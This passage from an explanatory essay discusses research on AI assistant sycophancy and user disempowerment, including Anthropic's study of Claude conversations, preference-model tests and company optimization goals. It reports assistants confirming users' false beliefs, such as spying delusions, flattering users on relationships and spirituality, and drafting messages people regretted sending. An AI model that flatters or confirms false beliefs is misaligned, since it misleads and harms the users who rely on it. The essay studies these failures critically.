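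A transcript doesn't show a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the risk. They had language models rate the risk in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, an assistant confirmed a user's belief that relatives or the government were spying on him. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

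The classifications were fairly rough. The main classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but by that measure, calling a severe case moderate counts as agreement. Anthropic's researchers were also studying their own company's product, and other assistants may do better or worse.

Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This held across subjects, so the popularity of a few topics doesn't explain it. The researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

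When a conversation showed signs that harm had already happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. They were much lower than average when users had acted against their values. Some users, for example, had sent messages the assistant drafted for them and came back to say they regretted it. But ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

The first result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret, and people who say they regret taking advice are unlikely to approve of it. The study also didn't follow the same people from approval to regret. The result for false beliefs is more worrying. Most of these users showed no regret, so asking for ratings later might not have helped.

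Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would favor disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the model to select the best answer to each prompt. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers chosen at random. Anthropic's training signal was therefore better than raw thumbs-up ratings would have been, but it did little to discourage disempowering answers.

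### What companies now say they aim for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that spending less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful.

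For some tasks, a company could measure the first aim quite well by checking whether a program runs, or by asking a user whether the letter she wanted is finished. For the woman with the difficult sister, it would have to wait until after Sunday to ask. Return visits are a worse measure, for the same reasons they are in feeds. Cheng and colleagues' participants were also more willing to return to the flattering chatbot, so a company that trained its model to bring people back could end up training it to flatter them.

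Anthropic's aim is closer to reflective preference. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, says that Claude should consider what people are asking for, the goals behind the request, their right to make their own decisions, and their long-term flourishing, rather than treat helpfulness as "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Under the constitution, people's reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. An accountant might happily let an assistant write her formulas for the rest of her career, but a student with an upcoming accountancy exam probably wouldn't.

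This standard makes better distinctions than return visits do, but it is harder to measure because it depends on what people would think if they reflected. A company could show users a summary of what they asked for over the past month and ask which tasks they wished they had done themselves. It could then test whether a change to the assistant reduced the share of such tasks. The answers would still have the usual faults of surveys, and people with false beliefs might report no regrets.

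Most published measurements cover assistants' answers rather than what happened to the people who received them. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and selected those in which people asked for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to assess sycophancy, based on whether Claude pushed back, kept to its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. According to results quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. On relationships, Opus 4.7 had half the rate of the previous model.

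That is clear progress on a fault that companies can define. Anthropic says it is still an open question what good guidance from AI means and how to measure it. An assistant could score well on a test of pushing back and still give bad advice, for instance by talking someone out of a sensible divorce.

A company that wants to reduce flattery may also find it fairly easy. Lee reports a simulation from Georgia Tech, published in October 2026, in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut the number of answers that went along with delusions by 73.8%. Lee also asks whether people would want that setting. Hall and Hart's participants preferred the agreeing chatbot, which suggests that many people wouldn't choose the setting themselves.

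Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this because companies hold the records. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies of how people use Claude and run them through a tool that protects users' privacy.

### Asking and remembering

An assistant can ask Ruth why she watches baking videos at nine in the evening, while a feed has to guess. In two minutes, the assistant could find out whether she is tired, learning to bake or avoiding something, and suggest a documentary only if she wants one. If someone asks ChatGPT whether to break up with her boyfriend, OpenAI wants it to ask questions and help her weigh the decision, not decide for her.

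An assistant that remembers conversations could also follow up on them. It might ask the woman on Monday how things went with her sister, which it couldn't learn from her thumbs-up on Thursday. It could ask Nadia, the guitarist, whether she still wants to play ten songs at a party or now cares about something else.

An assistant's memory of a user can also mislead it. If Emily has told an assistant that she wants a doctorate in chemistry, it might keep encouraging her through two miserable years because she once stated the goal clearly and never withdrew it. OpenAI found that in some cases memory made flattery worse. More information about a user makes it easier to predict what that person would like to hear, and Williams and colleagues' model needed only a short description to identify the users who would reward bad advice.

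An assistant also usually gets only one side of a quarrel. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the approving answers were less likely to mention the other person. Asking the user more questions won't correct this if they leave out the same facts each time. The questions can also change what people want, as a recommender can. Someone who has talked over her marriage with an assistant every night for a month may find it hard to tell which of her conclusions she would have reached alone.

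An assistant can also act on a mistaken idea of what someone wants. Some people in Sharma and colleagues' study asked Claude what to write to a partner or relative and sent its words unchanged. In one group of about fifty cases, some people regretted it almost at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".
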